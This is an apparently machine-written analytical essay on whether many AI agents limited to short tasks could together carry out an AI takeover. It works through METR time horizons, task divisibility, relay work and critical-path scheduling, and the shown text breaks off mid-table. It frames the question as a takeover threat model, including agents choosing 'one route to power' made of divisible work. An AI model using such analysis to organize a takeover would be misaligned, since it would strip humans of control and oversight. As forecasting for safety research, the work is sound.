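# Could many short-task AI agents carry out a takeover? Serial task length and divisible labor

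## What is being asked, and how is the length of a task measured?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It could happen by force or through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of economies, governments and armies until they can no longer regain it. Either route would require a great deal of work, plausibly years of it in human terms.

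Researchers typically rate AI systems by how many tasks in a fixed benchmark they get right. A newer measure, more relevant to a takeover, is the length of the longest single task a system can finish. For the best public models in late 2026, that is about a week of skilled human work. A takeover would presumably take years of work, but large human projects are not made up of year-long tasks either. Suppose 200 engineers spend three years on the control software for a new airliner. That is 600 person-years of work, yet quite possibly no engineer ever has an assignment longer than a few weeks. This works because someone divides the project into assignments, the engineers write down what they did, and other people check the pieces and fit them together. The question is whether many AI agents, each capable only of short tasks, could carry out a takeover in the same way, and how much of the work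 would have to happen one step after another, however many agents there were.

An agent here is a language model together with a scaffold, the software around the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. A simple scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results back to it. A more elaborate one stores notes, splits tasks and passes results between several copies of the model. So whether a system counts as one agent or a team of agents depends partly on the design of its scaffold.

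### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon, the measure that most of the later debate relies on. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56. One of the longest, making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster, took eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and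 recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling some 2,500 hours of work. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours give two hours, rather than the two and a half an ordinary average would give. David Rein, one of the paper's authors, says in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, that METR chose this measure because some people take many times longer than others and it did not want the slowest to dominate the result.

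Next the agent attempts every task, about eight times each in the original study, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

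The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If the ratio is five, the formula gives a β of about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). An agent on that curve still completes about one in eight tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and fails about one in eight tasks a tenth as long. These estimates for very long and very short tasks are somewhat uncertain, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit both ends separately.

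An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

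In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the paper's main authors describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" an AI can replace at 50% success. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time. An agent that runs all night may also have done nothing a person could not do in ten minutes.

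The people METR times are new to the task. They get the same instructions as the agent, without the background an employee picks up over months in a job. On a small set of METR's own code changes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. At those rates, a job that takes an insider one day would take a newcomer between one and nearly four working weeks.

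This matters for divided projects because an agent that picks up one piece of a large project is, like the newcomer, a low-context worker. It knows only its own piece and whatever someone has written down about the rest. METR's tests suit that case fairly well, with one large exception. Each METR task comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success, but in a real project someone has to write those as part of the work.

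### What counts as one task

A measure of task length needs a rule for what counts as one task, because otherwise several short tasks could be combined and counted as a long one. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour math problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

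The measure therefore already takes some account of whether labor can be divided. If a project splits trivially into one-hour pieces, an agent with a horizon of a few hours can already do most of it, whether the pieces add up to a week or a century. But the rule excludes only trivial splits, and a great deal of work can be split with effort. Someone has to decide where to divide it, define what passes between the parts, and accept some duplication and misunderstanding. Four people with a good plan might well be able to share an eight-hour task on METR's list. The horizon doesn't measure this, because METR times one person working alone.

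Rein raises a second complication in the AXRP interview, saying that one intuition behind task length is the number of actions a task requires, but conceding that this is hard to pin down. One of METR's hard tasks is to find two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of an old hashing algorithm, which Rein says is more a matter of expertise than of many actions in series. The host, Daniel Filan, adds that multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people know how to solve the equation. So two eight-hour tasks may differ greatly in how many steps they contain, and therefore in how well they could be divided.

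The idea of ranking AI by human working time predates METR's measurements, and Kwa and colleagues credit it to the researcher Richard Ngo. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed replacing the single threshold of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a series of levels. An AI counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms the majority of human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t for the task. A one-second AGI recognizes objects and answers trivia. A one-hour AGI does problem sets and most tasks in white-collar jobs, a one-day AGI negotiates business deals and develops new apps, and a one-month AGI founds a startup or supervises a large project. The list ends at one year because a one-year AGI beats people at "basically everything".

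Ngo's standard is much stricter than METR's, because it requires an AI to outperform most experts on most cognitive tasks, while METR's requires success only half the time on a suite of mostly software tasks. A one-week time horizon therefore doesn't make an agent a one-week AGI.

Ngo also extended the ladder to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together on a task for time t, and Ngo thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. The extension is the natural way to talk about very large undertakings. It runs in the opposite direction from the question here, however, since it sets one AI system against many people, and the question here is what many limited AI agents add up to. (A later proposal, the decomposed time horizon, compares an AI with a human team whose members are each replaced after a fixed time.)

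Ngo stops the ladder at a year because, in Ngo's view, longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, can almost always be broken into subtasks that "don't require full global context", even if such context often helps. If that is right, no project is too big for agents with a one-year horizon, which raises the question of whether a month or a week would be enough. But Ngo makes the remark in passing, with one example and no argument, and two commenters under the post challenge it. One points out that becoming a surgeon, or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes a person more than a year and is not obviously a bundle of shorter tasks. The other describes spending a month or two puzzling over an unusual design for a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, the commenter had developed their own concepts for thinking about the design and could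 say at once how a weaker laser would affect every other part of it. Ngo assumes that someone in this position could write those concepts down for a successor.

### Where horizons stood in late 2026

METR's first trend line showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Progress since then has been faster, and for much of 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure it well. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). An interval that wide means the test had nearly run out of tasks that the model could fail. The human times for the longest tasks were also poorly supported, since METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of its 31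 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks.

The set has since grown. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a factor of ten per year. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working month, 167 hours, by the middle of 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

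The new suite also includes open-ended work that no program can score, and the models did worse there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics, and less well where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

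The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumes.

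The more serious dispute is about work outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on tasks inside the two companies. It puts the real horizons at 80% success at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, and the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times higher. Those minutes are not directly comparable with METR's working week. If the week is a 50% figure, and the 2025 ratio of four to six between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the matching 80% horizon is about seven to ten hours, which is still far longer than Naam's figures. Part of the gap may come from context, since employees hand over work that relies on months of shared background, and METR's tasks do not. The more carefully a project is divided and the better its written instructions, the more it would resemble METR's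 tests rather than Naam's data.

Measured horizons are also longer in software than in some other fields. In the January note, the METR author put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software, and gave one model of the time a coffee-making horizon of about two minutes. The author also warned that horizons of months or years are hard to define, because most human tasks of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace someone who sees a manager every week, or someone who works alone for three years, and METR had no tasks that could settle which.

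### Three different lengths

The "length" of a large project can mean at least three things. Suppose a museum wants a printed guide to 200 objects. An editor spends 2 hours setting the format. Writers then research and write the entries, taking 5 hours for each. Once all the entries are in, an editor spends 60 hours reading them and writing an introduction that draws out the connections between them. Finally, proofreaders check the guide, taking half an hour per object.

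The total labor, which is everyone's working time added together, is 2 + 1,000 + 60 + 100 = 1,162 hours. One person would need 29 weeks.

The serial depth is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Here the chain is the format, one entry, the introduction and one round of proofreading: 2 + 5 + 60 + 0.5 = 67.5 hours. With 200 writers and 200 proofreaders the museum gets down to that figure, and a thousand more would not save it another minute. (If the printer then needs three weeks, that is external waiting time. It delays the guide and costs the museum no labor.)

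The longest indivisible piece is the longest stretch of work that one worker must do alone because no one can easily hand over the knowledge it requires. In the guide, this appears to be the introduction, which takes 60 hours. An agent's time horizon matters most directly for this third length. Agents with a horizon well above 5 hours could write all 1,000 hours of entries and still be unable to produce the introduction.

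Now suppose the museum gives the introduction to thirty editors in turn. Each spends two hours reading a few entries and adding to a shared set of notes, then passes the notes on. The serial depth is still 60 hours, because each editor must wait for the previous one to finish, but no one now works for more than 5 hours at a stretch. If the thirtieth editor, who has read a handful of entries and a great many notes, can write as good an introduction as someone who has read all 200 entries, then the introduction was divisible, and workers who can manage only 5 hours can produce the entire guide. But if a person can see the connections between objects only by having all of them in mind at once, neither the notes nor more editors will help.

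## Is a year of human work one long task or many short ones?

Every large project raises the question of whether many people with good notes can replace one person who knows the whole project, such as thirty editors replacing one who has read everything. Ajeya Cotra argued that they usually can in the March 2026 post that revised her forecasts. She goes through software jobs in order of length and considers how well each could be divided.

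A typical one-hour job, such as finding out why a single test fails, is very hard to divide among several people. If one person reads the error message, another adds a line that prints a variable and a third edits the code, none of them knows enough to choose the next action, because that depends on everything that has happened so far. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognizable parts, but they depend on each other. Whoever writes the rules of the game needs to know how the program draws the graphics. One person making a hundred small decisions over a day would probably finish sooner than a team.

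Two developers can split a month-long job, with one building a shop's checkout page while the other builds the screen that tracks its stock. Even someone working alone may benefit from writing a design document and a list of the remaining pieces. People nearly always divide jobs that take several years of labor. Cotra concludes that the longer a job is, the better it divides. Most software projects of many person-months may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each, just as a school math test with a hundred questions is a hundred thirty-second tasks.

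If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, other agents would each do a piece, and all of them would keep such good records that no agent would ever need to understand the whole project. Cotra gives the 80 hours as an example and doesn't derive it. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guessed, without much confidence, that most tasks would split into eight-hour pieces.

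The 80-hour condition is harder to meet than it looks because it requires agents to succeed "consistently". If that means 80% of the time, then at METR's 2025 ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, agents would need a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours, or two to three working months. At the late-2026 pace of progress, the best public models would take about another year to get there.

The argument from human practice also has a gap, because the people who take on a few weeks' piece of a long project have often already worked on the project for a year and know things that the written assignment leaves out. If newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, as METR's contractors did, an agent with an 80-hour horizon that starts afresh on every piece could manage only pieces that take an insider about 4 to 16 hours. The manager agents would then have to divide the project into much smaller pieces, about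 as long as the browser game, which is the length at which Cotra says work starts to divide badly.

Cotra herself thinks the extreme version probably won't fully work. Even on projects with extensive formal tracking, it helps a lot if everyone understands the larger picture in ways the tracking system doesn't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without this understanding could carry it out might itself be a two-month task. Agents limited to 80 hours then couldn't produce the plan that was supposed to make the rest of the work short enough for them.

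The seriousness of this problem depends on how planning time grows with the project. If one planner always needs a third of the project's length, a three-year project needs a year of planning, and agents with a two-month horizon can never get past six-month projects. Planning in layers might avoid this limit. A planner at the top decides on ten parts and what must pass between them, and ten other planners each do the same for one part. The longest stretch of planning might then level off at two months or less, however large the project became. Human organizations plan very large projects in layers, although their planners also talk to one another constantly and change the top-level plan when someone lower down finds that it won't work. Agents can sustain projects of any size only if the longest indivisible piece eventually stops growing. The claim that it does is stronger than Cotra's observation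 that long jobs divide better than short ones.

Cotra does give one reason to expect agents to get further than human teams. They are much cheaper and more patient, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than people would put up with. A project plan that took three times as much labor as the work itself would be absurd for a human company, but it might be acceptable for agents.

### Measuring difficulty by team time

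If long jobs can be split among people and short ones can't, the time one person needs may be a poor measure of how hard a long job is. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham, an economist who works on time horizon metrics at METR, proposed instead using the calendar time a large team would need.

For the failing test, solo time and team time are the same, because extra people can't help. For the browser game, they are nearly the same. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the two have been very similar throughout METR's set of tasks, which ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours, so the data couldn't show which of the two predicts whether an AI will succeed. Beyond about a day of work, they should diverge quickly, because people can do a growing share of the added work in parallel.

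This matters for forecasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that jobs with team times of 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours have solo times of 10, 25, 130 and 1,000 hours. Suppose also that team time is what makes a task hard for AI, and that the longest team time an AI can handle doubles at a steady pace. Over three doublings from 10 hours, the AI's horizon in solo time would grow by factors of 2.5, about 5 and nearly 8. METR's chart, which uses solo time, would bend sharply upward even though the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Cotra thought in March that this bend might be about to begin, and that it made the end of 2026 very hard to forecast.

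METR's January 2026 note gives another reason to expect a bend. A fully general AI would presumably have no limit on the length of task it could do, so at some point the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially. But METR had little data on how sharp the bend would be. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing that one assumption could move the predicted date of the first AI able to automate coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

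The bend was not obvious by late 2026. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). The November 2026 figure is 3.6 months, so the pace seems to have held steady while horizons rose from a few hours to a working week. This is only weak evidence against Cunningham's idea, because a week is not far into the range where solo time and team time should separate, and METR changed its task set between the two estimates. Cunningham has also pointed out that a consistent error in METR's estimated times for the longer tasks could hide an acceleration or create a false one.

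Team time is close to the serial depth in the museum example, plus time spent on coordination and any external waiting. It can't be shorter than the longest indivisible piece, because someone has to do that piece from beginning to end. But it can be far longer. If a project consists of 250 two-hour steps in strict order, even the largest team needs 500 hours, yet no worker has to do more than two hours of work plus some reading. So an agent whose horizon exceeds a project's team time has a long enough horizon for every piece, but a much shorter horizon might also be enough. Team time is therefore a better guide to how quickly a takeover could be completed than to how capable each agent would have to be.

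### The decomposed time horizon

A commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed a measure that deals with the second problem. Greenblatt had estimated that AIs already had a 50% horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The commenter suspected that these tasks were shorter than they looked, and argued that if an AI can use unlimited computation, the relevant length is the smallest T for which an unlimited supply of people could do the task with each person working on it for only T hours.

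The commenter's main example was rebuilding an existing program, given a set of tests and a working copy of the original. Someone new to the project picks a failing test, uses the original to find out what should happen, writes the missing code and reruns the tests to check that nothing else has broken. People who know almost nothing about the project as a whole could reliably move it forward this way, each working for a few days in turn. Looking for security flaws also divides well, since many people can search in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads. The commenter guessed that the real length of such tasks was a few days or a week. Such a crowd would make a great many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. The commenter saw roughly those faults in the programs that AIs were producing, which is some evidence that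 the AIs were succeeding in the way such a crowd would.

Greenblatt broadly agreed, but capped total labor at about 100 times what the task would normally require. On Greenblatt's definition, an AI has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a human team that works within that limit and whose members each get one week before a replacement takes over.

Without the cap, almost any task with a quick test would count as a one-hour task, given enough people. For example, a puzzle might depend on 20 yes-or-no choices, with a test that shows only whether all 20 are right. An expert would need 40 hours to work it out, but 1,048,576 people could each spend an hour trying a different combination, and one of them would succeed without understanding the puzzle. With the cap, the team has 4,000 hours, enough to try less than half a percent of the combinations, so somebody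 has to understand the puzzle. Greenblatt also had a practical reason for the cap. The AI results under discussion cost between 1% and 100% of what human labor on the same task would have cost, so it made little sense to compare them with unlimited human labor.

The cap also limits how much time people can lose to changing shifts. Suppose that each new arrival spends c hours reading the notes and writing new ones. In a shift of T hours, that leaves T − c hours for the work itself, and the project needs

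T / (T − c)

times its normal labor. If c is 6 hours, then 12-hour shifts double the labor and 8-hour shifts quadruple it. Shifts of 6 hours and 4 minutes multiply it by 91, and with shifts of 6 hours the project never advances at all. So even a cap as generous as 100 doesn't allow shifts much shorter than the time it takes to catch up. For most projects, catching up is probably what decides how short the shifts can be.

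A week means much more on this measure than on METR's, because people who each stay for only a week may together finish a project that takes years. Greenblatt thought an AI with a decomposed horizon of about a week could speed up AI research a lot, while an ordinary 50% horizon of a week would matter much less. He was very unsure how much a series of workers who each stay a week could achieve on the most important work, even with plenty of labor.

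The commenter agreed that AIs with short horizons could have large effects, perhaps even with the horizons they had in early 2026, given enough tedious work on training and scaffolds. But such AIs would learn poorly on the job, do best in fields close to their training, and speed up divisible work much more than other work. People would stay closely involved until later, which the commenter thought probably meant less concern about misaligned AI early on. If so, what such agents could do for a human employer would be a poor guide to whether they could take over, because they would have to attempt a takeover without the people who had been doing what the agents couldn't.

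### Rebuilding a program, measured in three ways

An example with invented numbers shows how much the measures can differ. A company wants to rebuild an old accounting program, and it has a working copy of the program and tests for 1,000 separate behaviors. A developer who knows the project needs 100 hours to design the new program's structure, 2 hours for each behavior and 100 hours at the end to make everything work together. The solo time is 2,200 hours, or about 13 working months.

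Now the company puts 50 developers on the project. The design still takes 100 hours and the final stage another 100. In between, the 50 developers share 2,000 hours of work, which takes them 40 hours, and spend another 20 coordinating. The project takes 260 hours in total, or six and a half weeks.

Finally, the company uses a relay of newcomers who each spend 6 hours catching up and writing notes. A behavior takes 2 hours, so a newcomer needs a shift of at least 8 hours to finish one. If newcomers can also do the design and the final stage in 2-hour portions, the project takes 1,100 shifts, or 8,800 hours. That is four times the normal labor but far below the cap of 220,000 hours.

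That last condition may well be false. A designer who leaves after two hours may take away a half-formed idea of how the parts should fit together, so the next designer may have to start again. If one person has to do the whole design, that person must stay for at least 100 hours.

| | Newcomers can continue the design from notes | One person must do the whole design |
|---|---|---|
| Solo time | 2,200 hours | 2,200 hours |
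| Team time | 260 hours | 260 hours |
| Shortest workable shift | 8 hours | at least 100 hours |

Solo time and team time don't distinguish the two cases, even though one needs workers who can stay with a problem more than twelve times as long as the other does. An AI that succeeded at the easier case would have finished a 13-month task, but it would only have shown that it could do work that people can do in eight-hour shifts.

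Rebuilding a program is an unusually favorable case, because the original already answers most of the design questions. Greenblatt notes that software is much harder to build bit by bit when it runs many processes at once or depends heavily on clever algorithms. In Greenblatt's view, the key factor is how well someone has to understand the complex whole before improving any part of it.

### Knowledge that builds up over months

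The lidar designer who commented on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* thinks that some work depends almost entirely on understanding the whole. The commenter imagines giving a person who is good with machines a very strange new one, unlike anything described on the internet. The person spends weeks or months taking it apart, putting it back together and adjusting it. By the end, they can answer a question about the machine after a second's thought and suggest improvements to it. The months matter more than the quick answer, because that is when the person built up a set of ideas that fit only this machine, as the commenter had done with the lidar.

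This is a more serious problem for divided work than missing paperwork, because even excellent notes about the machine would use concepts that the next worker doesn't have yet. People need months to learn a subject even from a good textbook, which is probably the best kind of handover note. In the formula above, c becomes very large. If a newcomer needs 200 hours to understand what the last worker understood, 80-hour shifts achieve nothing, whatever the budget.

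The commenter thinks language models are worse off here than people, because a month of work on a problem changes a person, while a model normally stays the same and can use only the text in front of it. The commenter argues that no text would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, and that language models will never be able to do a month of original lidar research, which would require AI with new algorithms. The comment dates from 2023, when Ngo placed existing systems near the one-minute level. Horizons have risen greatly since then, which is a reason to doubt that such research will always be beyond language models, but doesn't settle the narrower question of whether notes can replace understanding.

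Ngo replied that the framework already allows for the example. If the task is to spend a month on original lidar research, it takes a one-month AGI. If the task is to answer questions that one expert happens to have studied for months, the comparison is unfair to the AI. The commenter answered that month-long tasks differ greatly from one another. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might take a person a month, but AI could soon do it, partly because different workers can read different parts. Inventing a connected set of new concepts is much harder. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be smaller than the commenter did. Ngo also pointed out that a really good summary of a long novel, too, depends on seeing the connections between many ideas.

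Ngo's answer is a reasonable defense of the ladder, but it doesn't help the case for dividing the work, because it treats a month of lidar research as a single piece that takes a one-month AGI. Ngo's claim that projects can almost always be split applies to projects longer than a year, so some pieces could still take months and be impossible to split. The lidar work took "a month or two", and Cotra's guess for planning a six-month project was two months. Each figure is one person's impression, but they suggest that the hardest pieces of some projects take 170 to 330 hours, several times longer than the tasks the best public models could do in late 2026.

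Mathematics might contain even longer tasks. Cotra's candidate for a real year-long task is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Ngo uses Fermat's last theorem as an example of a project that can be split up. They may be thinking of different stages of the work. The smaller results that a proof rests on could each have been given to a different person, but nobody knows which results are needed until the proof exists, and finding that out may be most of the year's work. Even so, some of that year could be divided. If the mathematician spends most of it on approaches that fail and learns little from them, many workers could try those approaches at the same time, each for a week. The year is indivisible only to the extent that each failure changes what the mathematician tries next.

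Greenblatt's reply to the decomposed horizon proposal suggests that c may be much smaller for AIs than for people. Greenblatt writes that AIs are already extremely good, compared with humans, at taking in a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly. They may soon also be exceptionally good at leaving notes for other copies of themselves. An agent can read in minutes what takes a new employee a week. If that is enough to pick up where another agent left off, agents could work in shifts far too short for people, and experiments with human relays would underestimate what agents can do.

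But an agent can read about a project quickly without understanding it. When Greenblatt ran agents on very large software projects, they often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who barely knew the project, sometimes because they had lost sight of the bigger picture. This is the weakness Cotra expected. It may take little human time to correct, since Greenblatt thought that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a great deal, although the agents weren't especially good at using advice. Greenblatt's claim also covers only what someone has written down. Reading doesn't help if the lidar designer can't put the understanding into words, or doesn't know which parts a successor will need.

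The lidar commenter also points out that people who want to make money, do science or take over the world can choose which avenues they explore. The commenter meant this as another human strength that set questions fail to measure. But the same freedom would help agents that can manage only short tasks, because they would need only one route to power that consists of divisible work.

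## How fast can a project go if workers are unlimited?

Even a route to power made up entirely of short pieces would take time, because some pieces can't start until others are finished. Computer scientists and project planners have both studied how much time this adds, and both begin by drawing the project as a graph. Each job is a dot labeled with the hours it takes, and an arrow runs from each job to any job that has to wait for it. The total labor, W, is the sum of the hours on all the dots. The serial depth, D, is the largest sum of hours along any path of arrows. In the museum guide, W was 1,162 hours and D was 67.5.

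A team of p workers can't finish in less than W/p, the time the labor would take if nobody were ever idle, and it can't finish in less than D. Richard Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), proved that it doesn't need much more than that. Brent's result is about computer processors, but it carries over to projects:

time with p workers ≤ D + (W − D)/p

At any moment, either all p workers are busy or someone is idle. If someone is idle, every job that could have started has started, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. That chain starts at length D, so there can be idle workers for at most D in total. During the rest of the project, all p workers are busy and share the remaining labor. The proof works for any schedule in which no worker sits idle while a job is available.

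Suppose a project needs 300 person-years of work and its longest chain takes half a year.

| Workers | Longest the project can take |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 years |
| 100 | 3.5 years |
| 1,000 | 0.80 years |
| 10,000 | 0.53 years |
| No limit | 0.50 years |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 lowers this limit by 2.7 years. Adding another 9,000 workers lowers it by about three months, and adding 90,000 more lowers it by ten days. Extra workers start to help much less once the team has roughly W/D workers, which is 600 here. A team of that size needs at most a year, which is twice the minimum for a team of any size.

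Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, had used a similar argument against building computers out of many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this seemed to have to happen in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialized machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so extra processors could never make a computer more than five to seven times faster. Amdahl's article has no equations, but the usual statement of Amdahl's law is that if a share s of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly, p workers are faster than one by a factor of

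1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

which can never exceed 1/s. With s = D/W, this is just W divided by Brent's bound. In the example, s is 1/600, so the most that extra workers can achieve is a 600-fold speedup.

Whether Amdahl's law is discouraging therefore depends on s, the serial share of the work, which isn't fixed. In a note to a 2007 reprint of the article, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that this share can become negligible when people use more processors to tackle larger problems. Amdahl also concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. For AI agents, this means that once their number is several times W/D, making each one faster helps much more than adding others.

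### Finding the chain that sets the date

*Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) describes a method that Kelley and Walker developed for the chemical company DuPont to help project planners decide which jobs to hurry. Planners list the jobs and what each one has to wait for before they work out any dates.

Suppose a theater is putting on a play. Designing the set takes two weeks and building it takes four. Choosing the costumes takes one week and delivery takes another three. Once both are ready, the final rehearsals take a week. Working forward, the set is ready after six weeks and the costumes after four, so the play can open after seven. Working backward from opening night, the costumes could be two weeks late without delaying anything. Kelley and Walker call this slack "float". The set has no float, which makes it critical, and any delay to it delays the play.

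If the theater hires enough carpenters to build the set in a week and a half, the set is ready after three and a half weeks. But the costumes still take four, so the play opens after five weeks, and hiring even more carpenters would not make it open sooner. The chain of tasks that sets the opening date now consists mostly of waiting for a delivery.

Kelley and Walker count deliveries as jobs for this reason. They also give each job a "crash" duration, the shortest time it could take at any cost. A job might have room for only five people even if ten are free to work on it.

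Their first full test was a plan for a $10 million chemical plant, with 393 jobs and 156 constraints from design work and deliveries. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical, along with seven deliveries, three of which were missing from the list made by DuPont's regular schedulers. The team calculated that the plant could be ready two months early at no extra cost, or four months early for 1% more in direct costs. DuPont didn't run that project on the team's schedule, but it used the method for maintenance at its Louisville plant, where the average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93. Kelley and Walker attributed the drop mainly to better analysis.

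In another case, planners moved jobs within their float, but the schedule still needed 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Accounting for the shortage lengthened the critical path by about 20%. If large projects are generally like this, a campaign with far fewer agents than it could use might not be much slower, as long as the critical jobs never had to wait for an agent.

The calculation treats the length of each job as known. Kelley and Walker criticize a similar system, which the US Navy used for its Polaris missile program, for using average times, because that makes projects look faster than they are. Suppose ten jobs run side by side, and each is equally likely to take two weeks or four. The average is three weeks, but there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten finish in two, so the next stage almost always can't start for four weeks. A project that runs thousands of jobs at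 once spends much of its time waiting for the slowest. AI agents could reduce the wait by putting several copies on each job and using the first result, though that wouldn't help with jobs that are slow for every copy.

### Thinking time and waiting time

In the 300-person-year example, the half-year chain might consist of 0.2 years of thinking and typing and 0.3 years of waiting for a factory to build a part or an official to make a decision. If AI agents think ten times faster than people, the 0.2 years shrinks to 0.02 and the minimum falls from 0.5 years to 0.32. Thinking a hundred times faster than people would save less than one more week. Even infinitely fast agents would need 0.3 years, so thinking speed alone can't cut the minimum by more than 40%.

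The true minimum could be higher than 0.32 years, because faster thinking can change which chain is the longest. Suppose the project has another chain with 0.05 years of thinking and 0.35 years of waiting. This chain takes people 0.40 years and has float, but for agents that think ten times faster it takes 0.355 years and becomes the critical chain. The quickest plan for people may therefore not be the quickest for AI agents, which would do better with a plan that has more thinking and less waiting.

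Planners can sometimes shorten the waiting too. In Kelley's example, a builder pays for quick-setting concrete rather than wait for the ordinary kind to harden. A planner can also order a part before anyone knows whether the project will need it, and while an official decides between two options, a separate team can prepare for each. But preparing for every outcome soon takes a lot of work, since ten yes-or-no decisions in a row have 1,024 possible outcomes. Agents with abundant cheap labor could prepare further ahead this way than people can, but not for a whole campaign.

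### Deep projects and long pieces

The bounds on a project's speed don't depend on how long a task each worker can handle. A project of 1,000 one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, has a serial depth of 1,000 hours, or about six working months, even if no one works on it for more than an hour. In a second project, one person needs a working month (167 hours) to reach an insight, and that work can't be divided. Then 1,000 people can each do an hour's work based on the insight at the same time, so the serial depth is only 168 hours.

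| | Relay | Insight, then 1,000 short jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Total labor | 1,000 hours | 1,167 hours |
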